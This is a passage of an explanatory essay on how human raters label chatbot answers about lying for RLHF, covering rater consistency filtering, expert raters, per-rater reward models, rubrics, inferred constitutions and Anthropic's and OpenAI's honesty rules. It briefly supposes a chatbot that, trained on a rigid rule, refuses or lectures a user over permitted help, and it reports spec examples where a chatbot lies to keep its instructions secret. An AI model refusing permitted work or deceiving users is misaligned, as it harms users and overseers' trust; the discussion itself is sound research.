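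Huppert and colleagues found that speakers who said "lying is rarely okay" lost less trust than those who said "sometimes". A chatbot might therefore lose little trust by admitting exceptions if it also says they are rare. An answer of this kind would be worth including among the options.

The format is easy for raters, who only have to read a few short sentences, and each choice of one statement out of five gives the developer four comparisons, one with each rejected statement. But chatbots don't naturally produce five answers that differ by one word, so someone has to write them, and a reward model trained on such tidy sentences may not generalize to answers of several paragraphs.

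#### Asking for a reason

A rater's reason could show whether they chose A for its claim, its brevity or its confident tone, which the label alone can't show. GPT-4o's improvement also supports asking for reasons, though Gemini's slightly worse results count against it.

But looking for explanations can itself make people overgeneralize. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten invented vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had a unique colour, so people could learn the categories by memorizing the colours. The categories also followed a pattern, with mostly cold-climate vehicles in one and mostly warm-climate vehicles in the other. For half of the participants, the pattern had two exceptions.

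Some participants had to explain why each vehicle might belong to its category, and others said what they were thinking. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never learned to sort all ten vehicles, compared with 25% of the others. The explainers learned more about the pattern and less about the individual vehicles. In a second experiment, about which people donate to charity, explaining again led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions, but made no significant difference when they didn't.

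A rater asked why lying is wrong might similarly look for a reason that covers every lie, such as that lying destroys trust, and become more inclined towards "always". The comparison is loose, because Williams and colleagues' participants were learning new categories, while a rater already knows a lot about lying. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues may have avoided the problem by asking for explanations only after people had decided, and only about particular cases. A developer could do the same by asking why the woman should send her message, rather than asking for a defence of A.

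Reasons given afterwards may not be the ones that led to the choice. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Stanley (2019) quotes, argues that people usually construct their moral reasoning after reaching a judgement. If so, a rater who picked A because it sounded confident might sincerely explain that lying destroys trust. The developer would then mistake a preference for tone for a moral conviction.

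Written reasons are also expensive. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues paid $2.73 for ten decisions with explanations, or about 27 cents each, and the ten took people just under 11 minutes. Balagopalan and colleagues paid between four and six cents per label, averaged over all their question formats. The tasks, platforms and years differ, but the price difference would matter to a developer who collects hundreds of thousands of labels.

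The developer could keep most of the benefit by asking for reasons only when a rater's answers conflict. In the earlier invented example, 58 of 100 raters picked A, and 28 of those 58 would have permitted the lie to the violent husband. Asking raters about specific cases first would identify those 28, and only they would have to write reasons. One might explain that she took "always wrong" to mean that there is always some reason not to lie, and another that she hadn't thought of the husband when she chose. The developer could keep the first rater's label, with a note of how she read the sentence, and ask the second to choose again.

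## Filtering and selecting raters

Instead of changing the questions, a developer can also change the pool of raters, by discarding those who seem inconsistent or hiring people trained in ethics. Discarding inconsistent raters should remove some careless labels, but it wouldn't remove a rater who consistently says that lying is always wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for checking consistency in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

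### How to measure inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

One of their measures compares the scores a person gave to identical replies to the same message. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, but those 25 were all about small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values.

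PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so ratings were compared between prompts that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In three such pairs of prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

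The average ratings for these pairs help separate random error from systematic error. Between two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, which is consistent with random changes. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording may have pushed raters in one direction, or they may have thought that ignoring alarms really was worse. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

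The paper's main results use a different measure, the inconsistency ratio, which Ghafouri and colleagues calculated for PluriHarms as follows:

1. Three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and only the labels on which all three agree count.
2. For each theme in which a person rated at least five prompts, the researchers calculate the variance of those ratings, which measures how spread out they are.
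3. They draw random sets of the same size from all of that person's ratings and calculate the average variance of those sets.
4. They divide the first variance by the second.

A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

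### Why the consistent raters were stricter

People with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than people with above-median ratios. Discarding the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters.

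Ghafouri and colleagues also report in their abstract that filtering raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two. If so, keeping only the more consistent raters would change about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a developer who can afford only a few raters per prompt.

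Random error alone should not produce a 13-point gap. If both halves held the same views and each rating was off by a random amount, typically 30 points, the average of each half's roughly 7,500 ratings would typically be off by only about a third of a point. The less consistent raters must therefore have differed systematically from the others.

They may still have been right, because part of the gap could come from the limits of the scale. If a prompt deserves 95, a distracted rater can score it far too low but not far too high. Carelessness would therefore lower the average score for very harmful prompts and raise it for harmless ones.

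The ratio itself may also favour strict raters. In an invented example, two people rate five requests for help with a lie, all of which the language models have put in one theme.

| The lie | Strict rater | Rater who weighs context |
|---|---|---|
| Defrauding investors | 90 | 95 |
| Inventing jobs for a CV | 90 | 80 |
| Praising a weak employee in a reference | 90 | 40 |
| Keeping a surprise party secret | 90 | 5 |
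| Misleading a violent husband | 90 | 5 |
| Average | 90 | 45 |
| Variance | 0 | 1,390 |

The strict rater's ratio is 0, the best possible. If random sets of the other rater's ratings have an average variance of about 1,400, her ratio is about 1, as if she had no view about lying, even though she could give the same ratings next week. The strict rater also has the higher average rating, so a group of people like these two would show the same link between consistency and strictness even if everyone rated carefully.

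Ratings should also vary within a theme for the prompts in *PluriHarms*. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose mostly borderline ones for the final set. People's average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59). Someone who gave every prompt on a theme the same rating would have missed these intended differences.

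Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a rater can consistently apply an odd interpretation of the task, so consistency doesn't show that a rating measures the right thing. They also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They recommend asking better questions of people who form opinions on the spot instead of discarding their answers.

### What a filter does to ten raters

Suppose ten raters compare two answers, A and B, where A says "lying is always wrong". Four always choose A, and six weigh the context and choose B. A developer removes three of those six because their verdicts vary from one lie to the next. The share preferring A rises from 40% to 57%, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B.

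Suppose two of the four who chose A would permit the lie to the violent husband. The developer could keep all ten raters, ask them about specific lies and show these two that their answers conflict. If both switched to B, the share preferring A would fall to 20%.

| Method | Prefer A | Prefer B | Share preferring A | Gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 | 6 | 40% | −0.41 |
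| Remove three raters whose verdicts vary | 4 | 3 | 57% | +0.29 |
| Show raters their own contradictions | 2 | 8 | 20% | −1.39 |

The filter fails because it counts raters as inconsistent when they judge different lies differently. Repeating the same question is a fairer test, since a rater who accepts a lie about a surprise party can accept it again when asked later. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project at 50 cents a label.

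Asking raters the same question twice would catch people who click at random, but not people who overgeneralize, because someone who misreads "always" can misread it the same way both times. It could also penalize a rater for correcting herself. If she picks A, then thinks about the violent husband and picks B the second time, she looks unreliable, although her second label is better. The developer should ask why a rater changed her answer before discarding it.

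In discussing how people choose principles for chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest another test that comes closer to the problem. It would force people to make trade-offs, to see whether the principles they endorse in the abstract predict their concrete judgements. For lying, this would compare a rater's view on whether lying is always wrong with her verdicts on specific cases.

All these checks require knowing which labels came from the same person. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, RLHF datasets don't reliably include rater IDs, so developers often can't apply the checks to labels they already have.

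### Whether experts do better

Philosophers know what "always" commits them to and have practice finding counterexamples, which is a reason to prefer them as raters. But Lerner and Leslie doubt that this protects them from overgeneralizing, and experiments on a related problem give some support to that doubt.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) describes the best-known pair of cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. The order of the cases shouldn't affect whether either act is wrong, but it changed people's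 verdicts by a similar amount in all three groups.

The philosophers also said whether they accepted related general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The order in which the philosophers had seen the earlier cases substantially affected which principles they endorsed.

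Nobody asked the philosophers to judge a generic statement alongside its "always" version, so this doesn't show that philosophers overgeneralize. Adjusting a principle after thinking about cases can also be good reasoning, and asking raters about cases first relies on their doing this. But if the order in which a philosopher sees Push and Switch changes whether she accepts a principle, her answer is a poor standard for correcting other people's labels.

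More reflection doesn't seem to reduce order effects much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. Order affected their judgements as much as it affected other participants'. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

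Defenders of philosophical expertise have argued that experiments on ordinary people don't show that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. Tobia et al. point out that for this defence to work, philosophers' intuitions would have to be both different from other people's and better. In these experiments, philosophers were just as easily swayed by something irrelevant as other people were.

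Experts could still help with facts. A nuclear engineer could say whether the two reactor requests are equally dangerous, and a lawyer could say whether an invented job on a CV counts as fraud. But their expertise wouldn't settle whether lying is always wrong.

The order effects matter for ordinary raters too, because a developer who asks about cases first has to put them in some order. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that, in previous research, an act people normally find acceptable looks worse right after one they find unacceptable, while unacceptable acts aren't affected by what comes before. So a rater who has just condemned an investment fraud may judge the message to the violent husband more harshly than she otherwise would.

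Randomizing the order would reduce this error but not remove it. If half of the raters see the fraud just before the message, and this lowers their approval of the message by 10 percentage points, overall approval still falls by 5 points, because the other raters' approval does not rise to offset the drop. The developer could instead begin with the lies that most people permit, or separate the cases with unrelated questions.

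### Whose views reward models match

If training in philosophy doesn't make raters more reliable, a developer might instead recruit raters who represent the people who will use the chatbot. The choice of raters can greatly affect the labels. In Huppert and colleagues' pilot studies, government officials were far more likely than the other groups to say that lying is never okay. A developer who recruited such officials would probably collect many more absolutist labels, even if none of the officials misread the question.

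In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) measured how closely seven openly available reward models match the opinions of different groups. Many of the questions came from American opinion surveys, with data on how 60 demographic groups had answered. Yang had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

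How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. In PRISM, the match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 would be perfect. But the models tended to rank the demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their rankings agreed most for income groups (0.91) and hardly at all for citizenship (0.05). On the survey questions, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding instructions to the prompt didn't steer the models away from their biases.

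The results don't establish that Southerners wrote the labels. The conversion to percentages may affect the result, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will appear to have evenly divided opinions, and so will best match the most divided groups. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. All seven models date from 2023, and the surveys didn't test whether people treat norms as having exceptions. But the results suggest that a developer who recruits a balanced group of raters should still check what the reward model has learned.

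### Modelling raters separately

A standard reward model combines everyone's labels into one score. Suppose each of the four absolutists in the ten-rater example prefers A 90% of the time, and each of the other six prefers B 90% of the time. Together they prefer A 42% of the time, so a single reward model learns a gap of −0.32, which corresponds to a mild preference for B. But nobody in the group has a mild preference. Separate models would learn gaps of +2.20 for the absolutists and −2.20 for the others.

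Modelling raters separately preserves this split. The reward model could learn separate scores for each person, or for each group of people who answer alike. Li and colleagues found that fitting models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of harm ratings in PluriHarms, but left a lot of room for improvement.

Demographic traits predict an individual rater's judgements poorly. In PluriHarms, ten traits, including education, gender and experience of online abuse, significantly predicted ratings but together explained only about 2% of the variation. A developer who knew that a rater was a graduate with moderate politics could therefore predict little about which lies she would find acceptable. Modelling her individually requires many labels from her, and each person in PluriHarms gave 150.

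A cheaper approach keeps a single score but records how divided people are. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers conventionally collect one label per pair, which says nothing about disagreement. They had a language model produce ten simulated judgements of each pair and calculated a margin:

m = |k − 5| / 5

Here k is the number of simulated judgements that favour the first answer. The margin is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly. The larger the margin, the further the reward model has to score the preferred answer above the other during training. A 6–4 split over lying gives a margin of 0.2, so training pushes the model less to separate the scores of A and B.

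To test this, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with one correct answer, it barely changed (0.802 to 0.799). The gain is modest, and a language model simulated the raters' disagreement. If it treats "lying is wrong" as a rule without exceptions, it may simulate ten raters who all prefer A. The margin also shows how many people disagree but doesn't identify them, so it can't show whether the same people are absolutist about promises and theft.

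Researchers still dispute how much a single score loses when people's preferences differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, measures this loss by comparing people's average satisfaction under RLHF with the highest achievable average. Earlier work found that the gap could in theory be exponentially large, but Oko and colleagues argue that RLHF is a decent way to maximize average satisfaction. Even if they are right, a high average could still leave the four absolutists with answers they don't accept.

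### Disagreements to leave alone

Modelling each group of raters separately preserves their mistakes as well as their values. A developer still can't use a model of the absolutist group to distinguish the members who sincerely hold absolutist views from those who have overgeneralized.

Raters sometimes disagree because they read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and that checking each rater's consistency can't detect this, because both may apply their own meaning consistently. Two raters may also differ over whether lying is "always wrong" only because one of them means that there is always some reason not to lie. If they agree about what the woman should do, the developer should rewrite the statement rather than build a separate reward model for each of them.

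Suppose instead two raters understand the sentence the same way and still disagree. One says the woman should not send the false message and nobody should lie to keep a party secret. The other permits both lies but not the fraud. Each repeats her verdicts a week later with the cases reordered, and neither changes her mind after hearing the other's reasons. By the internal standard, neither has made an error. They disagree about values, and filtering out either rater would only hide that disagreement.

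The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should say about lying. She could follow the majority, have the chatbot explain that people disagree, or let its answer depend on the user. More labels would improve her estimate of how many people hold each view, but that estimate doesn't determine which option she should choose.

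## Written rules with exceptions, and honesty rules meant to be strict

Once a developer has decided how her chatbot should handle lying, she can write a rule that lists the exceptions and ask raters whether an answer follows it. Raters then don't have to remember the norm or think of the exceptions themselves.

### Judging one rule at a time

DeepMind tried this with a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) divided the goals of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Each participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies, as in ordinary RLHF.

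One of the rules forbids financial advice but allows general questions about investment. A rater is unlikely to overlook that exception, because she reads it together with the rule. This should help in the same way the knowledge test about male ducks did.

Glaese and colleagues trained one reward model to predict whether a reply breaks a given rule, and others to predict which reply people prefer. They then trained Sparrow to do well by both measures. A simplified calculation shows how the rule can correct the preferences. In the invented example where raters overgeneralized, A scored 0.32 higher than B. Now add the rule "don't call a moral norm absolute if most people accept exceptions to it", and suppose the rule model gives A an 80% chance of breaking it and B a 10% chance. If the developer subtracts w times that chance from each score, the gap becomes

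0.32 − w(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.32 − 0.7w

B scores higher whenever w is above about 0.46.

The correction overrules raters who sincerely believe the rule has no exceptions, along with those who overgeneralized. A developer may be entitled to do this with her own product, but she would be applying an external standard.

Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so, far less often than the baseline chatbots. That figure measures the chatbot's behaviour, not the accuracy of the labels. Glaese and colleagues gave raters a tutorial and comprehension checks, but the raters still sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and some of the requirements were ambiguous. A written exception reduces raters' discretion but doesn't remove it, because they still have to decide, for instance, whether "should people in their thirties own shares?" is a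 general question about investment or a request for advice.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 break a policy into smaller statements that one can check separately. Developers now often call such a list a rubric. A rubric for answers about lying might contain these three:

- The answer calls lying always wrong.
- The answer names at least one exception.
- Most people would accept the exception it names.

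Checking the first two takes only careful reading. Checking the third requires a moral judgement or a survey, so the developer knows to spend her money for good raters there.

### Turning raters' reasons into principles

Inverse Constitutional AI infers written rules from existing preference labels. A language model proposes principles that could explain each choice, and the method keeps those that best predict the choices in the whole dataset. The resulting list is called a constitution.

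Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Preferences* that a choice alone doesn't reveal the principle behind it. In their example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask what this means, but the second is longer and names the two words the chatbot doesn't understand. A rater preferred the second because of tone. In her written reason, she found the first reply a little snarky and thought it dismissive to ask the user to rephrase "in English". Her choice alone could also have meant that she wanted more detail.

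In the same way, a preference for A could produce the principle "give short answers", "sound confident", "don't encourage liars" or "treat lying as always wrong".

Bell and colleagues therefore start from reasons. They used part of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset in which raters explained their choices, and processed it in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles.
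2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarizes the most central principles in each group.
4. A language model applies each summary to the original pairs of answers, and the researchers keep the summaries that best predict what the raters chose.

If a principle is relevant to n pairs and predicts c of them correctly, its score is c / (n + 9). Adding 9 to the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that predicts 700 of 1,000 relevant pairs correctly scores 0.69, while one that predicts all five of its relevant pairs correctly scores only 0.36. A principle about justified lies would apply to few everyday conversations, so it would probably be dropped even if its predictions were always correct.

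Exceptions can also be lost earlier, because the researchers' prompts tell the language model to leave out the specifics of each reason and keep the general idea. If a rater explains that she chose B because a woman should be able to mislead a violent husband, the method might reduce this to "acknowledge nuance", and the developer would not see the exception.

Ordinary conversations rarely raise serious safety or fairness issues, so Bell and colleagues added a second source, the PRISM survey, in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. The final constitution takes five principles from HelpSteer2 and five from PRISM. One of the ten is "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone". A chatbot that applied this principle in every case could not draft the woman's message to her husband, and none of the other nine principles makes an exception for her.

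Fifty-one people compared this constitution with one inferred from the HelpSteer2 choices alone. Forty-one preferred this constitution for their own use. Forty-three rated it higher for moral grounding, and two rated it lower.

It isn't clear that the reasons caused this result. Only the new constitution included values from the PRISM survey, and every response that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, without seeing the whole lists. Their average ratings were slightly higher for the principles inferred from choices alone, although most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A fairer test would compare a constitution built only from reasons with one built only from choices, using the same pairs of answers.

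Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model on each constitution. For most of this training, GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers instead of a person. It read two answers and one randomly chosen principle, then picked the answer that followed the principle better, which produced nearly 4,000 labels per constitution. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions 11% of the time, compared with 37% for the other model. Again, the survey values may explain the difference.

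Using a language model as the judge is cheap, but the judge, not the rater, then interprets the principle. Many of the models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's tests seemed to read generics as universals. If the judge reads "avoid providing false information" that way, the developer will train on a stricter rule than any rater gave, despite having paid for the raters' reasons.

### What two developers tell their chatbots about lying

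Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how their chatbots should behave. Nolan (January 2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from training its chatbot, Claude, to follow a simple list. The replacement, *Claude's Constitution*, consists mostly of priorities and explanations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains more instructions, many with examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe its revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning a change to the rule on lying, but both revisions included small edits that the notes don't list.

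The documents describe the developers' aims. OpenAI calls its document "a target for where we want model behavior to go", and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| White lies | Forbidden, including saying you love a gift you dislike | Forbidden, including assuring a user who cheated that his girlfriend will forgive him |
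| Withholding information | Allowed if other considerations outweigh a weak duty to share, but not in order to create a false impression | Counts as lying by omission if it would materially change what the user believes, though some secrets justify it |
| Fiction and role-play | Not lying, because both sides know the chatbot isn't giving its own view | Inventing statistics for a satirical article isn't lying, because the user doesn't expect the truth |
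| Hiding which model a product uses | Claude may decline to confirm or deny it, but may not deny being Claude | The chatbot may claim not to know, if the business running it says so |
| Telling a direct lie | "Basically never" | Not by default, but explicit instructions can override this |

Anthropic and OpenAI are both knowingly stricter about white lies than many people are, but neither has written an honesty rule without exceptions. Anthropic deliberately leaves dishonesty off its short list of things Claude must never do, though it wants honesty to work in much the same way as the rules on that list. OpenAI makes honesty a default that a business or user can change by asking explicitly.

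OpenAI also ranks the options for a chatbot that has to protect confidential information. From best to worst, they are a good answer that doesn't reveal the secret, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the secret. In one example, OpenAI has told the chatbot never to use the word "delve" and to keep that instruction secret. After several attempts, the user asks whether it has seen a particular phrase from the instruction and demands a yes or no. The approved answer is "NO", which OpenAI labels a lie.

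A carefully written rule can have more exceptions than its wording suggests. Under OpenAI's rule, "unless explicitly instructed to do so, the assistant must never lie". But when a user tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, the approved reply is that the chatbot isn't aware of any such use. Nobody in that conversation told it to lie, unless OpenAI's separate rule against giving dangerous information counts as an instruction. OpenAI calls the reply a lie of omission, but a rater could reasonably call it an outright lie, because the chatbot claims not to know something it does know. Two raters with the same document might therefore label the reply differently.

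Neither developer discusses the woman's message to her violent husband, but both sets of rules seem to let the chatbot help her write it. Anthropic's honesty rule covers only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Drafting a false message for someone else isn't a lie by Claude, so whether Claude should do it depends on the likely harm, and here the lie prevents harm. OpenAI says that by default the chatbot shouldn't mislead third parties, which could include the husband, but the woman's explicit request can override that default.

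### Why a chatbot might need a stricter rule

Anthropic gives two main reasons for holding Claude to a higher standard of honesty than people. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them. And because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in the others.

For example, suppose half of the poems that people show a chatbot are good. If it praises all the good ones and, out of kindness, half of the bad ones, then it praises 75 of every 100 poems, and 25 of those, or one in three, are bad. Even a user whose poem is good then has reason to doubt the compliment. A friend who did this would mislead only the people who show her their poems, but the chatbot would do it to all its users, and they would soon learn to discount its praise.

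OpenAI also appeals to trust and warns that flattery erodes it, but it says less about why a chatbot should avoid the white lies that people tell.

The argument from scale is a fairly convincing case for a policy: a chatbot does better to have a rule against white lies, even if some of the lies would be harmless. It doesn't show that a person who pretends to like a gift has done anything wrong, since her lie affects one relationship. Someone can therefore accept the rule for Claude and still think it's fine to tell white lies herself.

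People sometimes make the same distinction between themselves and others. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes a strict personal code of honesty that allows only harmless jokes that end within minutes, but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. "I never lie" can be a commitment about one's own conduct without implying that lying is always wrong.

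The strict honesty rule has a drawback when a user wants comfort. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. This seems a good answer, though a user who wanted to hear "no" may notice that Claude didn't say it.

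### Telling raters which question to answer

"Never lie" can therefore be a poor description of human morality and a sensible rule for a chatbot. A rater comparing A and B needs to know which of these she is judging. There are at least three questions she might have in mind:

| Question | Example | Does a strict honesty rule for the chatbot settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right about when people may lie? | "Lying is always wrong" against an answer with exceptions | No |
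| Did the chatbot itself lie? | It tells a user that a bad poem is wonderful | Mostly |
| Should the chatbot have helped someone else to lie? | It drafts the message to the violent husband | No, on Anthropic's approach |

If the instructions don't specify whether raters are judging a rule for the chatbot or a claim about people, the labels can favour A without anyone overgeneralizing. Suppose 40 of 100 raters think they are choosing a rule for the chatbot, and all of them pick A because they want a chatbot that never lies. The other 60 judge the claim about people, and 18 of them (30%) pick A. The total is 58, the same as in the earlier example where the cause was overgeneralization.

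Adding a sentence to the instructions would be an easy way to reduce this confusion. For A and B, the sentence could be "Judge whether the answer is right about when people may lie, not whether you would want a chatbot to lie to you".

A strict honesty rule may even count against A. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid expressing more confidence than it has, and acknowledges that many people think white lies are fine. An honest chatbot could reply that it doesn't tell white lies, but that many people think some lies are permissible and a few are kind. That answer is much closer to B. Yet a rater told only to "choose the more honest answer" might pick A because it sounds like something an honest speaker would say. Huppert and colleagues' participants similarly favoured the politician who said "never".

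### Strict rules or good judgement

Anthropic acknowledges that rules, compared with judgement, make a chatbot's behaviour easier to predict, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for users to talk the chatbot into bad behaviour. The last advantage seems to matter for honesty, because if Claude could lie whenever a lie seemed kind, a user could get it to lie by inventing a sad enough story.

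Whoever writes a rule can't foresee every situation, and a chatbot that follows the rule rigidly may defeat its purpose. Anthropic generally prefers to develop good judgement in Claude and to explain the rules it does impose. It also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. Its example is a chatbot trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the user. The chatbot might learn to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

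Something similar could happen with lying. A chatbot trained never to lie, without being told why, might infer that lying is wrong for everyone, and then lecture the woman or refuse to draft her message. Anthropic presents the general claim as its current understanding and doesn't report an experiment on this case. A developer could test it by training one copy of a model on the rule alone and another on the rule with its reasons, then asking both about lies told by people.

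OpenAI relies more on written defaults. It argues that a chatbot can't practically work out every answer from broad principles during a conversation, and that trying would make it less predictable. Instructions or context can override most of the defaults, so they work more like generics than universals. OpenAI reserves its unchangeable rules for the most serious matters. If two of these rules conflict, the chatbot should default to doing nothing, which is predictable but can also cause harm.

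Strict honesty is harder if the woman has a chatbot answer her messages and her husband writes to ask whether she still lives in the city. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should decline to discuss where she lives, because it may withhold information but should basically never lie. But he may read the refusal as a yes. OpenAI deals with this problem in the "delve" example. If Claude declines every question about her whereabouts, including when she has moved, the husband learns nothing from any one refusal. A chatbot can follow such a policy from the first message, whereas a person confronted at her own door can't easily establish one in advance.

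A rater who saw only this exchange couldn't tell whether the refusal had protected the woman, because that depends on how the chatbot answers the same question when she really has moved. The developer would have to show the rater both conversations, or explain the policy, before asking which reply is better.
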